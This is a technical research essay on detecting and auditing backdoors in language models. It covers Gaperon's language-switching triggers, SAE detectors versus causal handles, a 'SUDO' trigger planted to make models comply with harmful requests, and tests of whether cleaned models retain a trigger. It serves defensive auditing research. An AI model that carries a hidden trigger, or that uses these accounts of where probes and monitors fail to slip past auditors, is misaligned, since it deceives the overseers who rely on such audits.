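Some of the best uses of probing don't require a causal claim, so its defenders can accept all this. A probe takes little compute to run at every layer and position, so it can narrow down where to intervene. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment supports this use. They selected 16 features by combining the probe's weights with how active each feature was. Ablating those features changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which confirmed that the probe had helped to find features that affected the model's behavior.

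To flag prompts that are likely to set off a backdoor, a monitor only has to score them higher than other prompts. It can do this using a by-product of the backdoor, if the by-product appears reliably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defends Anthropic's defection probes on these grounds. Xun makes a similar distinction between sensors and levers, and the Pythia results support the probes as sensors far better than as levers.

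But a by-product can change when the model does. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a probe to a model before reinforcement learning on code and applied it unchanged to later checkpoints, where its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. When they refitted the probe at each checkpoint, its accuracy fell only to 79.2%. Cleaning also changes the weights, so an auditor who built a monitor on the backdoored model has to validate it again on the cleaned one.

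## In a working backdoor, do the features that detect the trigger also control the payload?

Most of the evidence that models can leave readable information unused comes from models without a backdoor. Testing whether this also happens in a working backdoor requires a known trigger and a measurable payload. The Gaperon family of English-French language models, which includes Gaperon-8B, has both. The models have about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and each has two harmless backdoors from pretraining. The trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German.

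According to *Gaperon* (2025), the training data contained 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger. In a typical sample, an English text breaks off, the trigger follows, and the text continues in French or German, depending on the trigger. After training, the largest model switched languages on 99.3% of texts with the French trigger and 99.0% of texts with the German one.

An automatic language identifier can score this payload. The models also write French without the trigger, so researchers can compare the backdoor's path to French with the ordinary one. Three 2026 studies from the French research institute Inria traced the backdoor's path.

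### From the trigger's tokens to French output

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find where the models recognize the trigger. They ran English passages with the real trigger and again with a fake one, copied an activation from the first run into the second, and measured

effect = log p(y | fake trigger, copied activation) − log p(y | fake trigger),

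where y is the first token of a French or German continuation. The fake triggers were Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word, and they served as placebo triggers.

The signal that distinguishes real from fake triggers formed at the trigger's last token, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, whose signal first appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12.

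Lasnier and colleagues also asked whether the backdoor has its own attention heads. They ranked the heads by their effect in the trigger experiment, then by their effect in an experiment without triggers that compared French and English contexts before a French continuation. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two top-ten lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from this model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The lists shared at least three heads at every model size and in both languages. The researchers conclude that the triggers work through components that the models already use for language.

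Part of this overlap may arise because both experiments measure how likely a French word is. The heads that stood out most for French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, near the output. Heads that help to produce French would probably appear on both lists however the backdoor worked in earlier layers.

When the researchers ablated the shared heads, the models got worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, the ablation made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. Patching had identified heads that can carry the French signal but are not necessary for producing French in these models.

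*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French signal through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the trigger's tokens with noise, which removed the French output, and then restored one component at a time to its value from the run with the trigger. Their measure was

recovery = (D_restored − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise),

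where D is the average logit of a set of French words minus the average logit of a set of English words.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. Each head accounts for at most about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. The tokens must be in the right order within each word, but the order of the words matters little. Four of the five rearrangements of the words still made the model switch languages at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal did so 70% of the time. An auditor who trained a probe on this model with reordered triggers as negative examples would therefore label working triggers as harmless.

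The signal stays at the last position from layer 8 to layer 30, and no MLP in these layers adds to it. The final layer's MLP turns it into a preference for French words, with a recovery of about 62%. Attention in layer 17 contributes about 22%, but this varies a lot between prompts, and the researchers could not determine what that layer does.

The researchers trained a language probe at each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes detected ordinary French throughout but did not detect the backdoor's signal in layers 17 to 26. Yet replacing the activation at the last position, in any layer, removed nearly all of the French signal. This is almost guaranteed in late layers, because the model computes its next token from that position alone. The result is more informative in early and middle layers, where attention could have brought the signal back from the other trigger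 tokens.

From layer 16 to layer 29, the difference between a French sentence and its English translation points in inconsistent directions from one pair to the next, so there is no stable French direction. This result, from the paper's own check, weakens its description of the hidden signal as orthogonal to a French direction. The language probes' failure doesn't depend on this geometry. A probe trained to detect the trigger, however, would probably have succeeded in the same layers.

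Replacing the whole activation at the last position is a crude way to disable the backdoor, because that activation also carries all the other information the model uses to predict the next word. The researchers found that corrupting it could make the output nonsensical. A more precise intervention would have to separate the trigger's signal from the rest.

### A rule for telling detectors from causal handles

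Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, attempted this separation with SAEs. An SAE approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + Σ_j h_j d_j,

where d_j is the direction of feature j, h_j is how strongly the feature fires, and b is a constant vector. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream, on the output of the MLPs and on the output of attention, in the two smaller Gaperon models.

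The search for features that respond to a trigger compared three kinds of text: 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 pretraining samples without triggers. The translation requests matter because a feature that also fires on them may represent French, or the task of translating, instead of the trigger.

They scored each feature by its F1, which combines precision P, the share of its firings that occur on triggers, and recall R, the share of triggers on which it fires:

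F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One attention feature fired on 99.4% of French triggers, but its precision was 21.3%, so its F1 was 0.35. An F1 near 1 is hard to reach here because the pretraining samples alone contain about 100 million tokens, and with 5,000 triggers, a precision of 99.8% allows only about ten false firings.

However, the comparison has no placebo triggers and no clean model, so a feature with an F1 near 1 may fire on any odd Latin phrase at the end of an English passage, and it may not come from the poisoning.

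For control, Antoun and colleagues used two interventions on 100 prompts. In the ablation, they replaced the activation with the SAE's approximation, left out up to ten of the features with the highest F1, and counted how many triggered prompts still continued in French or German. They accepted the result only if the complete approximation, with no feature left out, preserved the switch on at least half of the prompts. Otherwise, the SAE itself would have broken the backdoor. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to activations on prompts without a trigger:

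x′ = x + α m_j d_j,

where m_j estimates the feature's maximum strength on clean prompts and α is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

They call a feature a detector if its F1 is high, and a causal handle if ablating it suppresses the switch on triggered prompts or steering with it causes the switch on clean ones. They count a feature as a candidate for the trigger's mechanism only if it is both.

### What happened at layer 15

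The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with SAEs whose training data contained extra triggers (about 1% of the examples instead of 0.02%). Each row describes a single SAE. The steering column gives the best result among its candidate features, and the "before" column gives the result with the complete approximation in place:

| Location and language | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Triggered prompts switched, before ablation | After ablation |
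|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, French | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| MLP, French | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Residual stream, French | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Attention, German | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| MLP, German | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
| Residual stream, German | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

A feature's F1 score is almost no guide to whether it controls the output. The attention feature for French made no errors in the comparison, but ablating the attention features left the backdoor intact. Ablating features in the residual stream nearly eliminated the switch. The language identifier classified 89% of continuations as English after the French ablation and 97% after the German one, so ablation did not simply wreck the text.

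The earlier circuit study suggests why the location of the edit matters. By layer 15, attention in layers 3 to 7 has already written the trigger signal into the residual stream. Editing layer 15's attention output removes only what that layer adds and leaves the earlier signal in place, while editing the residual stream removes what has accumulated so far. The attention feature may therefore be redundant in this model, but this doesn't show that later layers ignore it.

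Features that detect the trigger poorly can also matter for the payload. In layer 12 of the smallest model, no feature for the German trigger had an F1 above 0.25, but ablating the top features of one SAE lowered the rate of German continuations by 86 percentage points. Perhaps these features fire on German text in general. The drop could mean that the ablation cut the path from the trigger or that it damaged the model's ability to write German. Testing the ablated model on ordinary German prompts could distinguish these explanations.

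Whether the researchers found features that control the payload also depended on the SAE. At layer 15, SAEs trained on the ordinary data mixture had features that detected the German trigger with an F1 of up to 0.95, but ablating them reduced the rate by at most 2 points. When the SAE training data included the extra triggers, the largest reduction was 92 points. Two SAE designs each had a perfect detector for the French trigger, but the best French ablation reduced the rate by 79 points with the design in the table and only 6 with the other. The model was the same each time, so an auditor who finds no controlling feature with one SAE may need a better SAE.

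These numbers are the best results of a search over many SAEs, so they are a poor guide to what an auditor would get from the first SAE she trained. The confidence intervals, such as 81% to 94% for the French steering rate of 89%, don't correct for that selection. Still, selection can hardly explain a fall from 82% to 3%.

### Why German was easier to suppress than to induce

For German, the residual features at layer 15 passed the ablation test completely and failed the steering test completely. The results can differ because ablation can succeed when a feature is just one necessary part of a mechanism, while steering with a single feature succeeds only if that feature is enough by itself.

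For example, suppose German output needs two signals, a and b, the trigger switches both from 0 to 1, and the logit for German is −8 + 6a + 6b. The probability of German is then 0.03% without the trigger and 98% with it. Removing a from a triggered prompt lowers the probability to 12%, so suppression appears to succeed. Adding a to a clean prompt raises it only to 12%, so steering appears to fail.

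Something similar may happen in Gaperon. In the SAE behind the table's residual rows, the same feature is the best detector for both the French and the German trigger. Its firing alone therefore can't determine which language the model produces, so the choice must also depend on another signal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 layers had features that detected both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.8.

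Antoun and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. A single direction may not be enough to make the model produce a language so rare in its training. But another result in the paper suggests that this isn't the full explanation. With a different set of SAEs, one feature made the same model continue 93% of clean English prompts in German, so the right feature can be enough to make it write German.

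Some of the best detectors may also have failed the steering test because steering changed the model's activations too little. The steering formula scales each feature by its maximum strength on clean prompts. A perfect trigger detector hardly ever fires on clean prompts, so this maximum could be close to zero, and even α = 4 would then add almost nothing. This would not affect the ablation results, which are the stronger evidence that attention and MLP features at layer 15 do not control the payload.

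### Features that follow the decision

In the residual stream after the final MLP, at layer 31 (the last layer), the best French feature fired on 95% of triggers with 19% precision and mostly promoted common French function words. A third measure, gradient attribution, multiplies a feature's strength by the sensitivity of the French-minus-English score to that feature. By this measure, the feature was among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts.

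Both interventions contradicted that ranking. Steering with any of the layer's three candidate features produced French on at most 3% of clean prompts. Ablating all three did not lower the French rate on triggered prompts, which was 71% before and 77% after. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice the model has already made. Other features at the same layer presumably carry enough of the French output for it to continue without these three.

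Gradient attribution uses the slope at a feature's current activation to estimate how a small change in that activation would affect the output. Removing the feature entirely is a large change, and the model may still produce the same words if many other features support them. An auditor should therefore use attribution, like probe weights, to select features for intervention, not as a substitute for intervening.

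### Steering into French without finding the backdoor

Auditors usually don't know the trigger. To approximate this, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on data with every trigger removed. At layer 15, one residual feature from these SAEs steered 91% of clean prompts into French and another steered 93% into German, so both are causal handles by the rule above.

But these SAEs did not reliably preserve the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's approximation, without ablating anything, the French trigger worked on only 16% of prompts and the German one on none. An SAE learns to preserve what varies in its training data, and the trigger signal never appeared there. The features that steered the model well probably represent French and German as the model uses them in ordinary text.

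A Gaperon model without a backdoor would presumably also have such features, since it could also write French. Steering can succeed by evoking an ability that the model has anyway, so its success does not show whether a trigger is connected to that ability.

The trigger-free SAEs did better at layer 26, where their approximations preserved the backdoor. Ablating residual features there lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. Detection at that layer was poor, with an F1 of at most 0.17 for French. These features may again represent the languages, in which case ablating them would disrupt the payload directly. The condition was also only partly blind, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to choose which features to test.

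### Backdoor Attribution

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to plant three backdoors in each of two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. One made the model label sports news as world news, another made it answer every request with a fixed refusal after "Current year: 2024", and the third made it comply with harmful requests that contained "SUDO".

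The researchers first trained nonlinear probes, including a small neural network with 100 hidden units, on the activation at the last token. From the first layer on, the probes separated triggered from untriggered prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy. This shows only that the trigger is decodable, because the researchers trained the probes on backdoored models alone, with no clean model and no control task. It doesn't prove the paper's claim that the models contain "backdoor features".

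The next two steps intervene. Yu and colleagues took each attention head's average output on triggered prompts, inserted it into runs on clean prompts, and measured how much more likely the payload became. They then set the outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, to zero on triggered prompts. Finally, they added up those heads' average outputs to form a "backdoor vector", and subtracted it from the activation at the last token of triggered prompts or added it on clean ones. The table gives the ASR in each case, with the vector at its most effective layer:

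| Backdoor | Trigger, no edit | Trigger, 32 heads ablated | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
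| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

Without the trigger or the vector, the ASR was zero for all six backdoors. According to the abstract, ablating about 3% of the heads reduces the ASR by more than 90%. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version for the ICML 2026 conference. In the table, the claim holds for only two of the six backdoors. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5, the same ablation left the ASR above 90%.

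The backdoor vector has a stronger effect. For comparison, the researchers built similar vectors from randomly chosen heads. These vectors raised the ASR on clean prompts to at most 6.7% and left it above 70% on triggered prompts. The backdoor vector's effect therefore depends on which heads go into it.

But the comparison with random heads doesn't show whether the vector would also cause refusals in a clean model, and Yu and colleagues did not test that. They chose the heads for how much they promote the payload, so the vector may encode the payload more than the trigger. Llama 2 Chat could already refuse requests before it was poisoned. If adding the vector to the original model also made it refuse, the result on clean prompts would resemble the result with the Gaperon features that evoked ordinary French.

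For the refusal backdoor, the success measure also exaggerates the effect of the edits, because it counted a payload only if the output contained the exact refusal sentence. An independent reproduction, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, obtained similar attack success rates on both models, then had a language model classify each output as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. With 32 heads ablated in Llama 2, the exact sentence appeared on about 65% of triggered prompts, but the model still refused about 99% of them. The refusals that didn't match the exact sentence often differed only in saying "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

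Subtracting the vector did more, though less than the ASR suggested. At its best layer, it restored 46% of the good answers that Llama 2 gave without a trigger and 28% of those that Qwen2.5 gave. The best layer depended on the measure. In Llama 2, subtracting at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but 69.5% of the answers were a slightly different refusal. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Choosing the edit with the lowest ASR therefore finds where it best prevents one specific sentence, which may not be where the backdoor is easiest to disable. Ablating heads also made both models worse on ordinary prompts.

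### From working backdoors to cleaned ones

The Gaperon studies all examine the same two triggers in one model family, so they don't independently confirm one another. The triggers' payload is harmless and uses an ability that training encouraged. A backdoor that has to overcome a model's safety training may work differently. Antoun and colleagues could not train reliable SAEs on the largest Gaperon model, so the evidence that detection and control are separate comes from the two smaller ones.

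The experiments also examined only working backdoors. They show that a feature can detect a trigger perfectly without controlling the payload, but not how often cleaning leaves only such features behind. An auditor also can't apply the same rule unchanged to a cleaned model. The ablation test requires the trigger to work on at least half of the prompts. After cleaning, it works on almost none, so there is almost no payload left to suppress by ablating a feature that helps produce it. An auditor can still test steering, but a clean model may pass that test too.

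## How can one test whether a cleaned model still uses the trigger?

Suppose the auditor's probe has found a direction w in layer 16 of the cleaned Llama along which the trigger phrase moves the activations. The model no longer answers in French, so she can't judge the effect of ablating w by counting French answers. She needs to measure an outcome that can change while the attack success rate stays at zero.

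### The payload's log-probability

A language model assigns a probability to every continuation, including those it practically never produces. If the payload y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_n, its log-probability after prompt x is

log p(y | x) = Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_(i−1)).

If the payload is a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", y is that sentence. If the payload is a switch to French, the auditor can use French continuations of her passages as y. She should score only the first few tokens of each continuation, because any model tends to continue in French once a text has begun in French. Lasnier and colleagues translated their passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish, so the other three languages can serve as comparisons.

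The effect of the trigger is then

T = average of [log p(y | τ(x)) − log p(y | x)],

where τ(x) is the prompt with the trigger inserted. With natural logarithms, a T of 1 means that the trigger makes the payload about 2.7 times as likely. In the earlier example in which the trigger raised the payload's logit from −12 to −8 without producing any visible French, T would be about 4.

Researchers disagree about how much such graded measures show. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) edited GPT-2 Small while it completed sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". One edit reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, by 46.7% on average, but changed only 4.2% of its answers. Makelov et al. argue that the reduction still matters because three such edits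 together would reliably change the answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a percentage can exaggerate a trivial change. If an edit lowers the probability of one of two names from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for that name falls by about 50%, although the model's behavior stays the same. The auditor can avoid this problem by reporting absolute changes, such as the drop of only 0.005 in log-probability in this example. In a cleaned model, T may be close to zero, which would make any percentage of it meaningless.

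### Removing and adding the direction

To ablate the direction, the auditor makes the same edit as in amnesic probing. With w scaled to length 1, it is

h′ = h − (h·w) w.

Kim and colleagues applied this edit to refusal directions, at the last prompt token and at every generated token. The auditor makes the edit on both triggered and untriggered prompts, then recomputes T. If the edit changes the likelihood of French equally on both kinds of prompt, T does not change.

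If T falls toward zero, the trigger was raising the payload's probability through this direction. If T falls below zero, the trigger now makes French less likely, which points to a suppressor, since some other signal that comes with the trigger must be lowering the payload's probability. In the invented suppressed model described earlier, removing the trigger signal late in the network lowered the payload's log-probability by 8, but the payload was already so rare that ASR would hardly have changed. If T rises, the direction probably carries the suppressor's signal.

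An unchanged T is the hardest result to interpret. The backdoor may be severed, the edit may have come before the suppressor and removed the signal from both the path and the suppressor, or the model may have other copies of the path. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tested the last possibility in a poisoned Llama 2 7B Chat by undoing the weight changes from poisoning in selected parts of the model. Undoing them in every MLP removed the backdoor, but undoing them in every attention module did not. When they undid the changes only in consecutive MLPs, removing the backdoor took at least 12 layers, wherever in the network those layers were. When they also undid the attention changes, four to six layers were enough. If cleaning leaves a few of these layers intact, an edit at one layer can easily miss the others.

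The auditor may also have fitted her probe at the wrong position. Kim and colleagues first estimated their backdoor direction from the last token of the prompt, where auditors often place probes. Removing that direction from the output weights of the middle and late layers left the ASR at 100% on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. When they instead estimated the direction by averaging over all the response tokens, similar removal left the ASR at 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. So a last-token direction can have no effect on the payload even when the backdoor works on every prompt. The auditor should fit a second direction on response tokens, using the same English response after the triggered and untriggered prompts so that only the prompts differ.

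She can also add the direction to untriggered prompts:

h′ = h + α s w,

where s is the average distance that the trigger moves the activations along w. With α = 1, the edit imitates the trigger along this one direction. If French becomes more likely than it does after the same test on a clean twin, the cleaned model still connects the signal to the payload. A large α shows only what someone can force the model to do.

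The result of this test also depends on the layer where the auditor adds the trigger signal. In the invented suppressed model, adding the signal before the model computes the suppressor activates both the path and the suppressor, which cancel each other. Adding it afterwards activates only the path and raises the payload's probability from 2% to 98%. An auditor who tries only one early layer could therefore miss a complete path, so she has to repeat the test at layers throughout the network.

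### Exchanging signals with the backdoored model

An auditor who still has the model from before the cleaning can test whether the cleaning changed the activations the trigger produces at a given layer or the way later layers respond to them. Let Δ_B be the average difference between triggered and untriggered activations at that layer in the backdoored model, and Δ_C the same difference in the cleaned model. On untriggered prompts, the auditor adds Δ_B to the cleaned model's activations and Δ_C to the backdoored model's.

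| Δ_B in the cleaned model | Δ_C in the backdoored model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payload more likely | No change | The cleaned model has lost the signal, but its later layers can still respond to it |
| No change | Payload more likely | The cleaned model still produces the signal, but its later layers no longer respond or something blocks them |
| Payload more likely | Payload more likely | Both halves survive in weaker form, or a suppressor acts outside the transferred signal |
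| No change | No change | Cleaning changed both halves, or the two models no longer use matching directions |

A model that passes behavioral tests can still fit the third row. Suppose the payload's logit is −8 + rs, where s is the strength of the trigger signal and r is the strength of the model's response to it. With invented values of s = 1 and r = 12, the backdoored model produces the payload 98% of the time. If cleaning lowers s to 0.6 and r to 7, the rate falls to 2%. Putting the backdoored model's signal into the cleaned model raises that rate to 27%, and putting the cleaned model's signal into the backdoored model gives a rate of 31%.

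Before relying on such results, the auditor should add Δ_B to the backdoored model itself. If this doesn't produce the payload, the average difference is too crude to reproduce the trigger's effect. She should also transfer something harmless, such as the difference between French and English contexts, to check that the two models still use matching directions. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 work that transferred steering vectors between models by learning a map between their activation spaces. This could help if cleaning has rotated the representation, but the auditor would have to fit the map without triggered prompts, or the map itself might learn the missing connection between trigger and payload.

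The results will also vary with depth for reasons unrelated to a surviving backdoor. Near the input, Δ_B is mostly the embeddings of the trigger's words, so adding it resembles typing the trigger, which no longer produces French in the cleaned model. Near the output, Δ_B mostly makes French words more likely, so adding it would produce French in any model that knows the language. Kim and colleagues found a similar mixture of trigger and output when they translated their backdoor directions into the words those directions promote. The direction for the insult backdoor gave words such as "stupid", and the one for the secret-key backdoor gave "KEY" and pieces of the trigger "BadMagic".

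The informative measurement is therefore the earliest layer at which Δ_B makes the payload more likely. If that layer is 14 in the cleaned model but 26 in its clean twins, the cleaned model has kept some of the mechanism that the poisoning created between those layers.

### Choosing the controls

Pushing activations in any direction can change behavior, so the auditor has to compare each edit with others of the same size. Kim and colleagues removed the same amount from the activation as the real ablation, but along a random direction u:

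h′ = h − (h·w) u.

In Gemma, ablating the refusal direction lowered the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 95.3% to 48.4%. Three random edits lowered it to 92.2%, 85.9% and 72.7%, so the largest random drop was nearly half as large as the drop from ablating the refusal direction. Random directions had less effect when they were added. They raised refusals from 1.6% to at most 9.4%, while the refusal direction raised them to 34.4%. These experiments concerned refusal in models with working backdoors, but they show why an auditor needs to compare an edited model with randomly edited models as well as the unedited one. She also needs more than three random directions, because an effect larger than all three would still have a p-value of 0.25 by rank alone.

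Directions from placebo triggers are a stricter control than random directions, because the model may hardly use most random directions. The auditor computes the difference in activations between prompts with and without a placebo, scales it to the length of the trigger direction, and makes the same edits with it. Lasnier and colleagues used ten placebo triggers per language to average out the peculiarities of any single phrase.

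A researcher can check whether an ablation causes general damage by measuring the log-probability of Italian continuations and of ordinary English text. If the ablation lowers the log-probability of French and Italian continuations equally, it has probably disturbed the model's handling of foreign languages. Setting h·w to its average on untriggered prompts, instead of to zero, keeps the activation closer to normal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* replaces the trigger with neutral words for a similar reason, because random noise can disrupt much more in a model than the information it is meant to remove.

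None of these controls shows whether an effect comes from the poisoning. Three rare foreign words may make French slightly more likely in any Llama, and removing the signal that carries them would then lower French in a clean twin too. The quantity of interest is therefore

effect in the cleaned model − average effect in the clean twins.

If ablation lowers T by 0.9 in the cleaned model and by 0.8 in the twins, the cleaned model uses the trigger, but the difference of 0.1 gives little reason to suspect a surviving backdoor. If adding the direction raises the payload's log-probability by 3.0 in the cleaned model and by 0.4 in the twins, the difference of 2.6 is much more suspicious, provided that the twins differ little from one another. The auditor should fit a new direction in each twin, because a twin may represent the phrase along a different direction from the cleaned model's w. For transfers,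 she adds the same Δ_B to every model.

### When removing a direction does not remove the trigger

An ablation is informative only if it removes the trigger signal and little else. Both requirements can fail. In the earlier example, the activation is (t + n, n), where t is the trigger signal and n is unrelated variation. Removing the probe's direction leaves half of t in the first coordinate and adds half of t to the second. Removing instead the direction between the average triggered and untriggered activations, which is the first coordinate, eliminates t but also deletes n from a coordinate that later layers read.

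LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids both problems in this case. Let δ be the difference between the two average activations, μ the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and v = Σ⁻¹δ. For a label with two values, the edit is

h′ = h − δ · [v·(h − μ)] / (v·δ).

It measures the trigger along v, the direction where unrelated variation interferes least, and subtracts it along δ, the direction in which the trigger moves the activations. In the example, this removes t and leaves n in both coordinates.

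After this edit, the triggered and untriggered averages are equal, so any linear probe gives both groups the same average score. Under a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, variation in the scores around that average cannot lower the expected loss. So no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess on the data used to compute the edit.

But the later layers of a transformer can use information that a linear probe can't detect. In the earlier example, with triggered prompts at (0,0) and (1,1) and ordinary prompts at (0,1) and (1,0), both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE would change nothing, although an MLP could compute which prompts contain the trigger. Attention can also bring the information back from other positions after the edit. The auditor should therefore train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the layers after the edit before concluding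 from an unchanged payload that the model doesn't use the trigger.

Real backdoor directions also overlap with directions that the model needs, such as those for refusal. When Kim and colleagues removed the insult backdoor's direction from Gemma's weights without protecting refusal, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful responses to harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions and correcting for drift reduced the rise to 5.8 points. The backdoor direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the main refusal direction but 0.40 with the space spanned by all four, so a check against the main direction alone would have missed most of the overlap.

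An auditor who uses SAE features instead of a probe's direction must choose which features to test. The Gaperon experiments showed that features that respond to the trigger may have little effect on the output. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding for neurons in GPT-2 XL, where activity that closely tracked a concept could have little or no causal effect on tasks that used the concept. The auditor can choose features by their effect on the payload in the backdoored model, then test them on new prompts in the cleaned one. Antoun and colleagues require the SAE's approximation to leave the backdoor working. The auditor could instead require it to preserve most of T, if there is any T to preserve.

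### Edits that open a dormant path

An intervention can also produce the payload through a path that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output x comes entirely from the third value, because the network ignores the first and the second is always zero.

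Suppose we copy the hidden values for x = 5 into those for x = 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two coordinates equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit has the same effect on the output as changing the third value, even though the third value stays at 1. This happens because the first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the edit carries some of that difference into the second coordinate, which is connected to the output but wasn't affecting it before.

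In GPT-2 Small, they trained a single direction to carry the order of the two names. They learned one such direction inside an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and one in the residual stream. They then copied activations between sentences that differed only in that order:

| Copied between sentences | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
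| One direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The MLP's whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and copying the whole activation had no such effect. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They consider the residual stream less prone to this problem because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it.

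Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that a correct direction can fail the check. Both sides agree that the third value in the three-value network carries the signal, but removing the part of that direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of its effect. Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure in the MLP. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained to produce one particular answer shows little more than that the model can give that answer. An auditor who searches the cleaned model for a direction that produces French would have the same problem.

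The dispute matters for suppressed backdoors because, in an equivalent description by Makelov and colleagues, a component may contain two subspaces whose effects on the output normally cancel, and the edit changes only one of them. A suppressed backdoor also has two parts that cancel, a path and a suppressor. If an edit brings the payload back by separating them, the auditor may have exposed the backdoor or exploited a cancellation that exists in any network. It doesn't matter to her whether the second case is called an illusion. She can distinguish the two by searching for a direction in the clean twins with the same method and amount of data, and checking whether it works as well there.

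### What researchers have measured in cleaned models

A search found no 2025 or 2026 study that carries out these interventions on a purified or unlearned language model, although a wider one might. Kim and colleagues intervened on activations before cleaning but only observed them afterwards. In Gemma with the insult backdoor, the trigger originally moved the activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. After cleaning, that shift was gone, but triggered prompts still had a somewhat larger component in the refusal directions than untriggered ones. The cleaned model's output matched the payload's keywords on 3% of prompts both with and without the trigger, so the remaining trace had no visible effect on behavior. Ablating the trace and measuring T would show whether it had a hidden effect.

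Bouger and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved the last-token activation of each attention head and MLP on prompts with a given trigger. They then compared the unlearning run that had targeted this trigger with a run that had targeted another, and added up the differences between their shifts to get a distance. The smaller the distance, the lower the trigger's remaining attack success rate (ASR). In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between distance and ASR averaged 0.93.

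This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the points come from successive steps of the same training runs, in which both quantities tend to fall over time. In addition, the measure records how far each component moved but not in which direction.

The attack success rate stayed high until the distance reached a critical value and then dropped sharply, which the researchers interpret as a threshold in the model's internal changes. But they generated text by always choosing the most probable token, so the backdoor could weaken steadily and still produce French every time until an English word became more probable. Tracking the payload's log-probability during unlearning would distinguish a gradual decline from a real threshold. Restoring the old activations of the components that changed most would then test whether those changes had stopped the French output.

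## What does it show if the backdoor returns quickly under retraining?

If the auditor ablates the trigger direction without changing the likelihood of French, and adding the direction has no more effect in the cleaned Llama than in its clean twins, then the cleaned model apparently doesn't use the trigger information. But further training might reconnect that information to French faster than it would teach the same rule to a model that never had the backdoor.

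In a reactivation test, the auditor trains a private copy of the cleaned model on a few examples of the old backdoor and records how quickly the attack success rate rises. She then repeats the test on clean twins. This comparison is essential because an ordinary model can also learn the backdoor. Bouger and colleagues planted each of their backdoors with only about 500 poisoned passages.

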